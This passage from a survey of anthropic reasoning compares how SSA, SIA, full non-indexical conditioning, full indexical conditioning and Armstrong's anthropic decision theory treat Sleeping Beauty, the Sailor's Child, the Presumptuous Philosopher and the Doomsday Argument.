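| Reference class used with SSA | Beauty's credence in heads | The Prince's, once he sees Beauty awake |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own awakenings | 1/2 | 1/3 |
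| Both people's awakenings | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| All human awakenings | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |

FNC gives the answer 1/3 for both Beauty and the Prince. The test counts against the reference class that produced the answer 1/2, but not against SSA itself, since the two agree under any class that includes them both. Neal objects that 2/5 depends on the number of companions and abandons the idea behind 1/2, that Beauty learns nothing by waking. A defender of 1/2 can also reject the premise of the test, because if indexical knowledge counts as evidence, Beauty and the Prince have different evidence: she knows that she is Beauty, and he knows that he is not.

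### The Sailor's Child

Neal's next case involves no memory loss. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not yet read. You are his child and know all this, but you have not seen the guide and don't know whether you have a half-sibling.

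In Neal's Sailor's Child problem, a sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one or both of two women who live in different cities. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city is listed first in a guide to ports. Suppose you are his child and don't know which city is listed first. Your mother had a one-in-two chance of having his child on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. Your mother, who serves as the companion in this problem, will agree. If you later find that your city is listed first, your credence becomes 1/2, because the sailor would have had you whichever way the coin landed, and this corresponds to Beauty learning that it is Monday.

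SSA gives a different result if the reference class contains only the sailor's children. Whichever way the coin lands, a random child of his has an even chance of living in your city, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2 until you read the guide, when it rises to 2/3. Lewis gives the same figures for Sleeping Beauty, but they are harder to defend here because your mother's credence would go from 1/3 to 1/2 on the same information.

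The comparison with Beauty is still disputed. She knew on Sunday that she would wake, whereas the sailor's child might never have been born. Neal regards the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as "children" of the Sunday one, and thinks that the closeness of the relationship makes no difference. Those who agree with Lewis think that Beauty's certainty of waking is the decisive difference between the cases.

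### Two kinds of Presumptuous Philosopher

More observers mean more chances for someone to have your memories, so full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) also seems to support the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. Neal replies that critics fail to distinguish theories that put more observers in the same space from theories that make the universe larger.

For differences in density, Neal returns to Marochnik's theory that planets like Earth form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose this region contains a hundredth of the stars, and that a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Neal then adds companions, a dozen intelligent plasma beings in the atmosphere of every star. Those in the Sun notice humans on Earth. As far as they know, the Sun could be anywhere in the galaxy, so a planet like Earth is a hundred times less likely on Marochnik's theory, and the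 odds against that theory become 100 to 1. They then discover that the Sun lies in the special region, where both theories allow such planets, and the odds return to even. Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which is no evidence that it lives *only* in acidic lakes.

FNC and SSA+SIA give humans the same odds as the star-beings at each step. Under SSA alone, with planet-dwellers as the reference class, humans would end up favouring Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1. If the reference class includes all intelligent beings, humans and star-beings agree again, but their final odds then depend on the number of star-beings, which seems irrelevant to where planets form. The odds are 100 to 1 if star-beings are few and 1 to 1 if they vastly outnumber everyone else. Neal concludes that the philosopher is right to prefer the theory with the denser population.

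This is easier to accept for a factor of a hundred than a factor of a million, and Neal himself gives an example of the harder case. You calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then from Einstein's that it has a billion. Before you have checked your work, FNC makes the second figure a million times more likely than the first, while ordinary reasoning makes them equally likely.

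Neal answers that real observers can affect one another, which limits how dense they are likely to be. Other species might have colonised Earth or made contact, and you remember nothing of the kind. Let *p* measure how readily intelligent species arise, and let *kp* be the number of them expected to interfere with Earth. The probability that someone with your memories exists is then proportional to

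p × e^(−kp)

This is greatest when *kp* = 1, so FNC does not favour ever denser life. Many separate factors contribute to *p*, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, so no single factor has to rise much. In Neal's worked example, one such factor has a prior mean of 0.111. FNC raises it to 0.137 if species cannot interfere with each other, but leaves it unchanged if the potential for interference is high. The empty sky also makes it somewhat more likely that technological civilisations destroy themselves, though this effect is much milder than the pessimism of the Doomsday Argument.

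FNC also counts heavily against anthropic explanations in physics. Suppose one theory permits a single set of physical laws, which fits all your observations. In another, the same number of universes is spread over 10⁵⁰⁰ sets of laws, of which 10¹⁰ allow intelligent life and 10⁶ fit your observations. The odds against the second theory are 10⁴ to 1 under SSA on its own, which leaves out the lifeless universes, and 10⁴⁹⁴ to 1 under FNC.

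Neal has no comparable defence for theories that differ in the size of the universe. If one predicts 10²⁴ galaxies and another 10¹², FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Companions who use FNC will reach the same conclusion, so their agreement is not an independent check. Neal questions the prior probabilities instead. Suppose the large universe is shaped like a torus and the small one like a sphere. Evolution has given us no instincts about the shape of the universe, so calling the two equally likely is as arbitrary as any other choice of priors. Supporters of the small universe could also add a trillion similar but separate universes to their theory, and FNC would then favour both theories equally.

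Neal therefore sees no clear grounds for rejecting FNC here. But Bostrom's original case stipulates that the theories start out equally probable, and doubting that stipulation does not show that the philosopher would be right if it were true.

### Universes that contain every memory

In a universe of moderate size, FNC can deal with misleading evidence without SSA. Faulty equipment has probably given some distant astronomer a reading of 2.7 kelvin, whatever the true temperature is, but that astronomer does not have the rest of your memories. Someone with all your memories, including that reading, is much more likely to exist if the reading is correct.

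The argument fails if the universe is large enough to contain people who share all your other memories but got different readings. To estimate how large that is, Neal supposes that each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores just one bit, which gives about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. The observable universe has room for perhaps 10⁴² observers in its whole history.

Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, objects that the multiverse may well be so large that someone with your memories would exist whichever theory is true. FNC would then leave every theory at its prior probability. FNC also favours universes of this size, because they make your existence most probable.

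Neal concedes that inflationary cosmology, in which the early universe expanded enormously, implies an infinite universe where FNC no longer solves the freak-observer problem. He advises ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life, because he doubts that the difference between a vast universe and an infinite one could affect conclusions about local matters. This is a reasonable answer for Sleeping Beauty, but it does not help with Bostrom's original question of how to test theories that imply every observation occurs somewhere. Hartle and Srednicki accept this limit, whereas Neal hopes that a more general version of FNC will do better.

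Tomasik suggests dividing credence equally among everyone you cannot distinguish from yourself. This can indicate where you are in a given multiverse, but not which multiverse exists. In 2015 he added that most of his earlier reasoning was partly confused, and that you should think of yourself as all of your copies at once.

### Credences that change predictably

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong describes another problem with FNC, one that does not require a vast universe, in *Anthropics*, a post on LessWrong. Suppose there is either one copy of you or a hundred, with equal probability, and all copies have had identical experiences. Someone with your memories exists in either case, so under FNC your credence that there are a hundred copies is 1/2.

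Each copy now tosses a coin, and you see heads. The probability that at least one copy sees heads is 1/2 if there is only one copy and almost 1 if there are a hundred, so your credence in a hundred copies rises to 2/3. It reaches about 0.97 after five tosses and tends towards 100/101 with further tosses. Any other sequence of results would have had the same effect, so you knew before the first toss that your credence would rise. Normally, if you are certain that you will soon have good reason to be more confident, you should be more confident already. Forgetting the results would also lower your credence again.

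Armstrong argues in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* that SIA has a similar fault. Suppose someone tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately if it lands tails, but only after a minute if it lands heads. Under SIA, the odds favour tails by two to one during that minute and are even afterwards. A commenter replies that you have lost information, since you no longer know that you are the original. That reply does not help FNC, because all the copies in the coin-tossing example used against FNC exist from the beginning.

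Another commenter defends FNC by pairing it with a decision theory in which you choose for all your identical copies. Before the tosses, the odds are even, but a choice made in the larger world counts a hundred times. After many tosses, the odds favor the larger world by 100 to 1, and you choose only for yourself. The larger world gets 100 times the weight in both cases, so your bets need not change even though your credence does. Neal could add that assuming exact copies is the kind of fantastic assumption he warns against, since real people's experiences differ from the first moment.

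### Full indexical conditioning

Neal named but set aside another rule, full indexical conditioning (FIC), which would keep the credence at 1/2 in Armstrong's example. In his description, each observer has a unique "essence" as well as memories, and conditions on both. A second awakening has the wrong essence, so it gives Beauty no second chance to match the evidence, and her credence in heads is 1/2. Neal considered the essences mystical and unnecessary.

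Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, revived FIC with random sampling in place of essences. They credit Neal's paper as their direct inspiration, though they end up disagreeing with it. Their reasoner, Alice, conditions on her existence and on being the observer sampled:

P(existence and sampling) = P(existence) × P(sampling | existence)

The first factor is the one FNC uses, and the second is 1 divided by the number of observers in the reference class. As with SSA, the sampling need not have actually happened. One can imagine simulating a universe and outputting the details of one randomly chosen inhabitant.

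Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell. She knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about national populations. If W people come from Wales and U from the United States, the existence factor is proportional to W and the sampling factor is 1/(W + U). Their product is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If she initially thought every share equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4, which favors the wrong country but is not wildly overconfident.

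Brewer and colleagues think FNC does much worse when Alice asks how common life is. Let θ be the chance that life arises on a suitable site, such as a habitable planet, and φ the chance that life, once begun, produces observers. FNC multiplies the prior by a factor proportional to θφ. Brewer and colleagues use priors that give equal weight to each power of ten, so that θ is as likely to lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ as between 0.1 and 1. FNC's factor exactly offsets this weighting, making all values of θ from nearly 0 to 1 equally likely. Alice therefore becomes 99.9 per cent sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites.

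FIC removes this result. More observers make Alice's existence more likely but make it less likely that she is the one sampled, and the two effects cancel. This leaves only the probability that the universe contains any observers. With a million sites, this rules out values of θφ far below one in a million but provides little evidence about larger ones. Neal's limit on the density of life cannot help FNC avoid the result here, because Alice knows nothing about the sky. But someone who accepts his argument about the star-beings may accept the 99.9 per cent, given those priors.

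The sampling factor also brings back the Doomsday Argument. Given her birth rank, Alice is equally likely to exist for any total population N large enough to include her, and the sampling factor is 1/N. In Neal's example, the probability of a long future drops to 0.001 again.

Neal had argued against the factor 1/N with a reversed version of the Doomsday Argument. In his example, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you will be the last to die because you are alone on an island on the far side of the Earth. If you apply the factor, you should suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated the number of people who ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference in a similar case, but reply that strong evidence about the past would outweigh it, and that every statistical method misleads the few people who get unusual data. That is a fair reply about the past, but we have no such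 records of the future to outweigh the ordinary Doomsday Argument.

They also extend FIC to people who pool their evidence. If Alice and Bob meet, the sampling factor becomes 1/N², with a correction if people tend to meet others like themselves. Hartle and Srednicki had used the same idea to ridicule sampling, arguing that nobody would treat the fact that a paper's two authors are both human as two independent draws from all the intelligent beings in the solar system.

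FIC still needs a reference class. Brewer and colleagues maintain that the choice of class does not affect any substantive conclusion if the class is large enough for the question. A class that is too small turns FIC into FNC, since the sampling factor is always 1 if Alice is the only member. They say that the choice among larger classes appears to matter only when one works with population sizes instead of proportions. Being Welsh, for example, is evidence both that Wales makes up much of the United Kingdom and that the United Kingdom makes up much of the world, whichever class one starts from.

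This defence does not apply to Beauty's coin, because her question is not about a proportion. Her existence factor is twice as large on tails as on heads. If the class contains only her own awakenings, the sampling factor is half as large on tails, and her credence in heads is 1/2. If it also includes the Prince's awakenings, the sampling factor is 1/3 on heads and 1/4 on tails, and her credence is 2/5. With all human awakenings, it is about 1/3. SSA gave the same figures. The answer does converge as the class grows, but only because the sampling factor becomes almost the same for heads and tails, and FIC then gives the same result as FNC.

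Enlarging the reference class can therefore undo FIC's distinctive results. If the Doomsday example also includes 10²⁰ observers on other planets, the size of the class barely depends on whether there will be 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ humans. The probability of a long future then returns to about 1/2, unless the size of the human population is also evidence about the populations of other species. If the class includes every rock in the universe as well as every observer, its size hardly depends on how common life is, and Alice is again 99.9 per cent sure that life is abundant. Brewer and colleagues offer intuitive arguments for their claim and leave a formal theory of reference classes to future work.

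## Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and the later case for the self-indication assumption

SSA, SIA, FNC and FIC are rules about what Sleeping Beauty should believe when she wakes. Armstrong asks what she should do, and argues that this question has an answer even if the question about belief does not. He introduced his method, anthropic decision theory (ADT), in *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011), the first of a series of forum posts, and revised it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). Armstrong uses "SIA" for the combined rule SSA+SIA, as do SIA's more recent defenders.

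### Why bets do not settle the matter

One might try to infer Beauty's proper credence from the bets she should accept. Suppose that every time she wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin lands tails. If she should pay up to £2/3, her credence in tails should apparently be 2/3, as SIA implies.

But the price also depends on how she makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her choice brings about, which is a single purchase. Under evidential decision theory, she also counts what her choice indicates about other choices. If the coin lands tails, she will buy on both days or on neither, because she will reason identically each time. Suppose she follows SSA, gives tails a credence of 1/2 and cares equally about both awakenings. At a price of £x, her expected gain is

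½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive for any price below £2/3, the same limit that SIA gives under causal decision theory. The highest acceptable prices are:

| Credence in tails | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| 2/3 (SIA) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

A Beauty who stops buying at £2/3 could therefore hold either credence. Long-run frequencies don't settle which credence is right, because two-thirds of awakenings follow tails but half of the experiments do. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* likewise finds that neither bets nor frequencies give a clear answer.

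### Three principles and a coupon

ADT avoids the problem by using only the probabilities that an outsider would assign, which are 1/2 for each side of the coin. Armstrong adds three principles:

- **Consistency over time.** An agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
- **Irrelevant outside details.** If two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about.
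- **Irrelevant inside details.** Identical copies can only choose alike. If two problems allow the same joint choices, with the same payoffs to each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both.

The first principle is enough for a Beauty who cares about all her awakenings. On Sunday she works out what she wants her later selves to do, and they do it. If she adds up their gains, buying at £x is worth 1 − 3x/2, as in the calculation above, so they should pay up to £2/3. If she averages their gains, she counts 1 − x on tails instead of 2(1 − x). Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so they should pay only up to £1/2. A Beauty who adds therefore bets as if she followed SIA, and one who averages bets as if she followed SSA, though they disagree only about how to value their copies.

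In Incubator, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, but the second principle allows the copies to act as if someone had made one. Armstrong supports this principle by imagining that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday. She would have no reason to pay to get those memories back, since they would not help her decide about the coupon.

### Selfish copies and wider sympathies

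Selfish agents need the third principle because they do not share their copies' goals. Suppose heads creates either Beauty or an exact copy called Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. An outsider assigns probability 1/4 to Beauty alone, 1/4 to Snow White alone and 1/2 to both.

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she ignores the world in which only Snow White exists. Her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ¼x, and she pays up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty identifies with whichever copy exists on heads, because it has the same mind. She therefore counts the loss in both heads worlds, so her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she pays up to £1/2.

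A causal decision theorist can object that the third principle tacitly relies on evidential reasoning, because it treats the copies' choices as a package. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all benefit if everyone followed the principle, so they would want others to adopt it. But a causal decision theorist may still prefer that others follow the principle without following it themselves.

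The averaging Beauty's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she cares about *m* other people besides her copies, her limit is

2(1 + m) / (4 + 3m)

That is 50p if there are no others, 60p if there are two, and almost £2/3 if there are a thousand. The formula also gives the credence in tails under SSA when the reference class contains *m* other observers. For example, adding the Prince's two awakenings to the class gave a credence of 2/5 in heads, and so 3/5 in tails. Neal had complained that choosing a reference class looks like an ethical judgement about who counts, and in ADT it is an ethical judgement. Armstrong compares the problem of reference classes to a familiar difficulty with judging outcomes by average welfare.

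### Agents who are not identical

To extend the method to agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, that belief leads them to decisions that make it true.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates. If two identical players believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, so the belief is false.

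An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking, meaning a link between agents' decisions that holds if they all believe in it, with any agent who would do the same. It then takes the action with the best expected result given that link, using the probabilities an outsider would assign. Suppose two agents want money for the same cause, but each has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it 5p more. They can safely assume that they will choose alike at prices below about 67p or above about 72p, but not in between.

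Agents with different aims may also disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating. ADT then needs a rule for dividing the gains. Armstrong assumes there is such a rule but does not provide one. He therefore recommends this part of the theory as useful but does not claim that rationality requires it.

### The philosopher and Doomsday under ADT

Armstrong applies anthropic decision theory to the Presumptuous Philosopher by supposing that philosophers, like other observers, are more numerous in the larger universe. With Bostrom's ratio, there might be one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion in the larger. A philosopher who adds up everyone's gains will accept odds of a trillion to one on the larger universe, because a trillion philosophers share in any win there. One who cares only about himself will bet at even odds. On this account, the case seems paradoxical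 because people imagine a selfish philosopher betting as an altruist would.

That explanation works only for psychological selfishness. If the smaller universe could have contained any one of the trillion philosophers, a physically selfish philosopher had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing there. He should therefore accept trillion-to-one odds, for the same reason that the physically selfish Beauty pays £2/3. Armstrong overlooks this when he says that selfish philosophers bet at even odds.

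For the Doomsday Argument, he compares two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives a certain danger, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. Let the probability of each be 1/2, and use Neal's totals of 10¹⁴ humans if humanity survives and 10¹¹ if it does not. Someone who values the average gain per human divides each payout by the number of people who ever live:

- Survival coupon: ½ × 10⁻¹⁴
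- Unrelated coupon: ½ × (½ × 10⁻¹⁴ + ½ × 10⁻¹¹)

The averaging agent values the unrelated coupon about 500 times as much as the survival coupon. Under SSA, the credences differ by the same factor, about 0.001 for survival and 0.5 for the other event. But the averaging agent has no special fear of extinction. It values the survival coupon less because more people would share each pound. An agent who adds up gains values the two coupons equally.

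### Can a decision theory replace beliefs?

ADT can be used to work out which coupon to buy, but it doesn't give the probability that humanity will survive, which many people want to know whether or not they can bet on it. Armstrong replies that the usual arguments for assigning definite probabilities fail when agents have copies. Adlam reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Self-Location* (2024), arguing that rationality never requires anyone to adopt particular credences about purely self-locating matters, and that in practice such credences express our goals.

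The forum essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes the opposite view. It concerns the combination of SIA with evidential decision theory, which allowed Beauty to pay up to £4/5. On Sunday she would object, since paying 75p at each awakening loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. The essay replies that this conflict arises only if she has a certain decision theory and cares about her copies, and that neither is a reason to change her beliefs about the coin. Someone who agrees can still use ADT to choose actions, but will not accept it as a substitute for a theory of belief.

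Armstrong returned to anthropic probabilities in *Anthropics in infinite universes* (2021), where he treats anthropic questions as fairly ordinary probability questions and says that different definitions of probability answer different questions. This softens his earlier claim that probability is the wrong tool, but it does not make a single credence correct for every purpose or change the coupon prices.

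### Adelstein's argument for SIA

Others continued to look for a single correct rule of belief. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument and even stranger conclusions. An early birth rank is always evidence for the smaller of two possible populations. Adelstein argues that only SIA can cancel this evidence, because only SIA treats one's own existence as evidence for the larger population.

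Adelstein's examples show how odd the shift can be. Suppose a device will soon destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, and nothing else threatens humanity. With Neal's two population totals, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent. In a more extreme case, only a hundred royal flushes in a row can prevent an immensely populous future, and a believer in the Doomsday Argument should expect them. Adelstein maintains that the probability of a future chance event should not depend on its consequences.

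Bostrom said of the Adam and Eve case that probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein answers that the objection concerns what Adam ought to expect, whether or not he turns out to be right. Ćirković suggested that Adam should expect something to stop him from carrying out his plan. The random number generator is a good reply to this, because the 47 is by stipulation the most likely way for humanity to end early.

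A better defence is to exclude later people from the reference class. Adelstein responds with a version of Adam who doesn't know who he is or when he lives. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human will have no descendants or enough to bring the total number of humans to ten billion. A voice then tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be the first if there are no descendants, but had only a one in ten billion chance of it if there are ten billion humans. He should therefore become almost sure that he will have no children.

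Bostrom can still reject the last step. On his theory of observer-moments, Adam may use different reference classes before and after the announcement, so he can stay at even odds. But then he should expect his credence in the larger population to rise on average, because learning that he was born late would prove the larger population, while learning that he was born early would leave his credence unchanged. Adelstein calls this "heads I win, tails we're even". FNC has the same fault in universes that contain every possible memory. Adelstein has therefore not shown that every alternative to SIA leads to Doomsday, but the alternatives that avoid it violate a basic rule of updating.

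Bostrom's hybrid answer to Sleeping Beauty makes him a "double halfer", someone whose credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after learning that it is Monday. Double halfers face a related objection. In a variant by Titelbaum, the experimenters also toss a coin on Tuesday, which affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that *today's* toss lands heads? A double halfer gives 1/2 to "Monday and heads", 1/4 to "Monday and tails" and 1/4 to Tuesday, when the chance of heads is again 1/2. Her credence that today's toss lands heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, although every toss is fair. Someone who gives heads 1/3 gets 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, disagrees with the philosopher Pust and argues that this is a special problem for double halfers. They must let the known chance of heads fix their credence about Monday's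 toss but not about today's.

### Is SIA any less presumptuous?

Adelstein also has to defend the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning. SIA can make someone confident that an unlikely past event produced many people, but not that an unlikely future event will, because an early birth rank cancels the effect. We often infer unlikely past events from present evidence, and Adelstein regards one's own existence as evidence of this kind.

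SSA can also put a philosopher at odds with scientists. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all much like us. Under SSA, we would be very unlikely to have been born so late, so a philosopher could tell the archaeologists that their data must be wrong. Adelstein takes the comparison from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also prefers SIA. Carlsmith adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, which moderates the position of a philosopher who accepts it. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in SIA, and would otherwise think the two theories of the universe's size equally likely, still gives the smaller universe about a 5 per cent chance, so the experiment would be worth running.

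Adelstein argues for the assumption by imagining a vast number of eggs, of which either all or only a few million hatch into people. Someone who hatches has strong evidence that all the eggs hatch, at least if everyone first spent a few seconds inside their egg wondering about their chances. Adelstein thinks those few seconds cannot matter, so the evidence is just as strong without them. Bostrom would say they do matter, because a person in an egg already exists and can wait to see what happens, while a merely possible person cannot. Bostrom and Olum had left this disagreement unresolved.

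### Infinite populations

SIA has a more technical problem with large numbers. Suppose there is an infinite list of theories, the first with 2 observers, the second with 4, the third with 8 and so on. Their prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers, so every theory gets a weight of 1. Infinitely many equal weights cannot be scaled to add up to 1, so SIA cannot assign probabilities to the theories. This happens because the *expected* number of observers is infinite, even though every universe on the list is finite. SSA can handle this list, but it too fails in an infinite universe, where an observer's share of the reference class is undefined.

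Adelstein accepts Bostrom's complaint that SIA makes an infinite universe certain, and says it even supports the existence of every possible person. He points out that other philosophers, such as David Lewis, who held that every possible world exists, have reached similar views on independent grounds.

The harder question is how to compare two infinite universes. Adelstein faces it when answering Katja Grace, who argues that SIA leads to its own doomsday argument. We see no aliens, so something must prevent life from spreading through space. The obstacle could come early, such as the difficulty of life arising, or late, such as civilisations destroying themselves. SIA favours a late obstacle, because more observers then reach our stage. Adelstein replies in part that an infinite universe would contain the same number of people either way. But if all infinite populations count as equal, SIA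 also no longer cancels the Doomsday shift.

Armstrong suggests counting the observers inside a sphere, taking the proportion who make a given observation, and letting the sphere grow. If the proportion settles on the same value wherever the sphere is centred, that value is the probability. Ordinary observers can then be said to outnumber freak ones in an infinite universe. He admits that the sphere's radius is not well defined in relativistic spacetime, and that other ways of taking the limit may give other answers. Infinite universes are less of a problem for ADT, which still works with infinitely many agents if there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be.

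### Solipsism and the defence of SSA

Lacki argues that SSA leads to solipsism, the belief that no other minds exist. Suppose you give solipsism a prior probability of only one in a billion. If it is true, you are the only observer, so a random observer is certain to be you. If about 10¹¹ other people have lived, SSA makes the chance about one in 10¹¹. The odds on solipsism become

10⁻⁹ × 10¹¹ = 100 to 1

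The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) favors solipsism even more strongly. If an observer-moment lasts 100 seconds and the average person in history lived ten years, each life contains about three million observer-moments. The odds that only your present moment exists then rise by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷. Bostrom trusts conclusions that hold for many reference classes, and Lacki notes that solipsism does very well by this test, since it follows from almost any class that includes more than you at this instant.

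SSA's defenders can answer by describing solipsism in more detail, as Lacki also proposes. A lone mind could have imagined many different lives. If it was equally likely to imagine any of 10¹¹ lives, the chance that it would imagine yours is one in 10¹¹, and SSA gives solipsism no advantage. The reply depends on how one assigns probability to imaginary lives, but a solipsist has to explain why you experience this life in particular.

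SSA also has a simple motivation. Brewer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that before you know what your memories contain, you know only that they are one of the sets of memories the universe produces. SSA gives these possibilities equal weight within each universe, without assuming that possible people compete to exist. This makes SSA a reasonable starting point for someone who finds the certainty about infinite universes that SIA implies worse than the Doomsday Argument.

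### Rejecting the sampling method

Lacki rejects both rules. If experimenters run a one-day and then a two-day version of Sleeping Beauty, a third of the awakenings occur in the short version, so a credence of 1/3 in that version is correct. If they run only one version, chosen in some unknown way, Lacki sees no reason to start with a bias against the short one and recommends 1/2.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, illustrates the same distinction with wolves. If a forest contains a pack of five and a pack of ten, the odds are two to one that a wolf seen at random belongs to the larger pack. If the forest contains only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone is sure to show you a wolf, the odds stay even. Burock thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher's case is like the second forest, since only one universe exists and you were bound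 to observe yourself in it.

Supporters of SIA deny that you were bound to exist, so the comparison assumes what they dispute. Burock answers that it is already settled which universe is actual. But a coin that has already landed is settled too, and people can still learn from evidence which side is up.

Burock objects more broadly that observers have no special role in this reasoning. In one of Leslie's examples, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in a later one. Someone with an emerald should be 5000/5003 confident of living in the later century. The same calculation applies to green balls in two groups of those sizes. Burock concludes that anthropic rules are just ways of coping with an unknown selection process, and that statisticians already have better tools for this.

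He then presents a dilemma. If an observer's first-person knowledge is irreducible, nobody can identify and count such states from outside, so there is no reference class. If it is reducible, physics can describe observers like anything else, and ants would serve as well. He illustrates the second possibility with a robot lost in a library, which only has to update a stored location when it reads "You are here" on a map.

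A defender of SSA or SIA can accept the robot example and still ask what the robot should conclude if a thousand identical robots might be reading identical maps. Burock also treats measurements of the cosmic background radiation as ordinary evidence that distinguishes between theories, but he does not explain how the measurements could distinguish between them in a universe large enough to contain Bostrom's freak observers.
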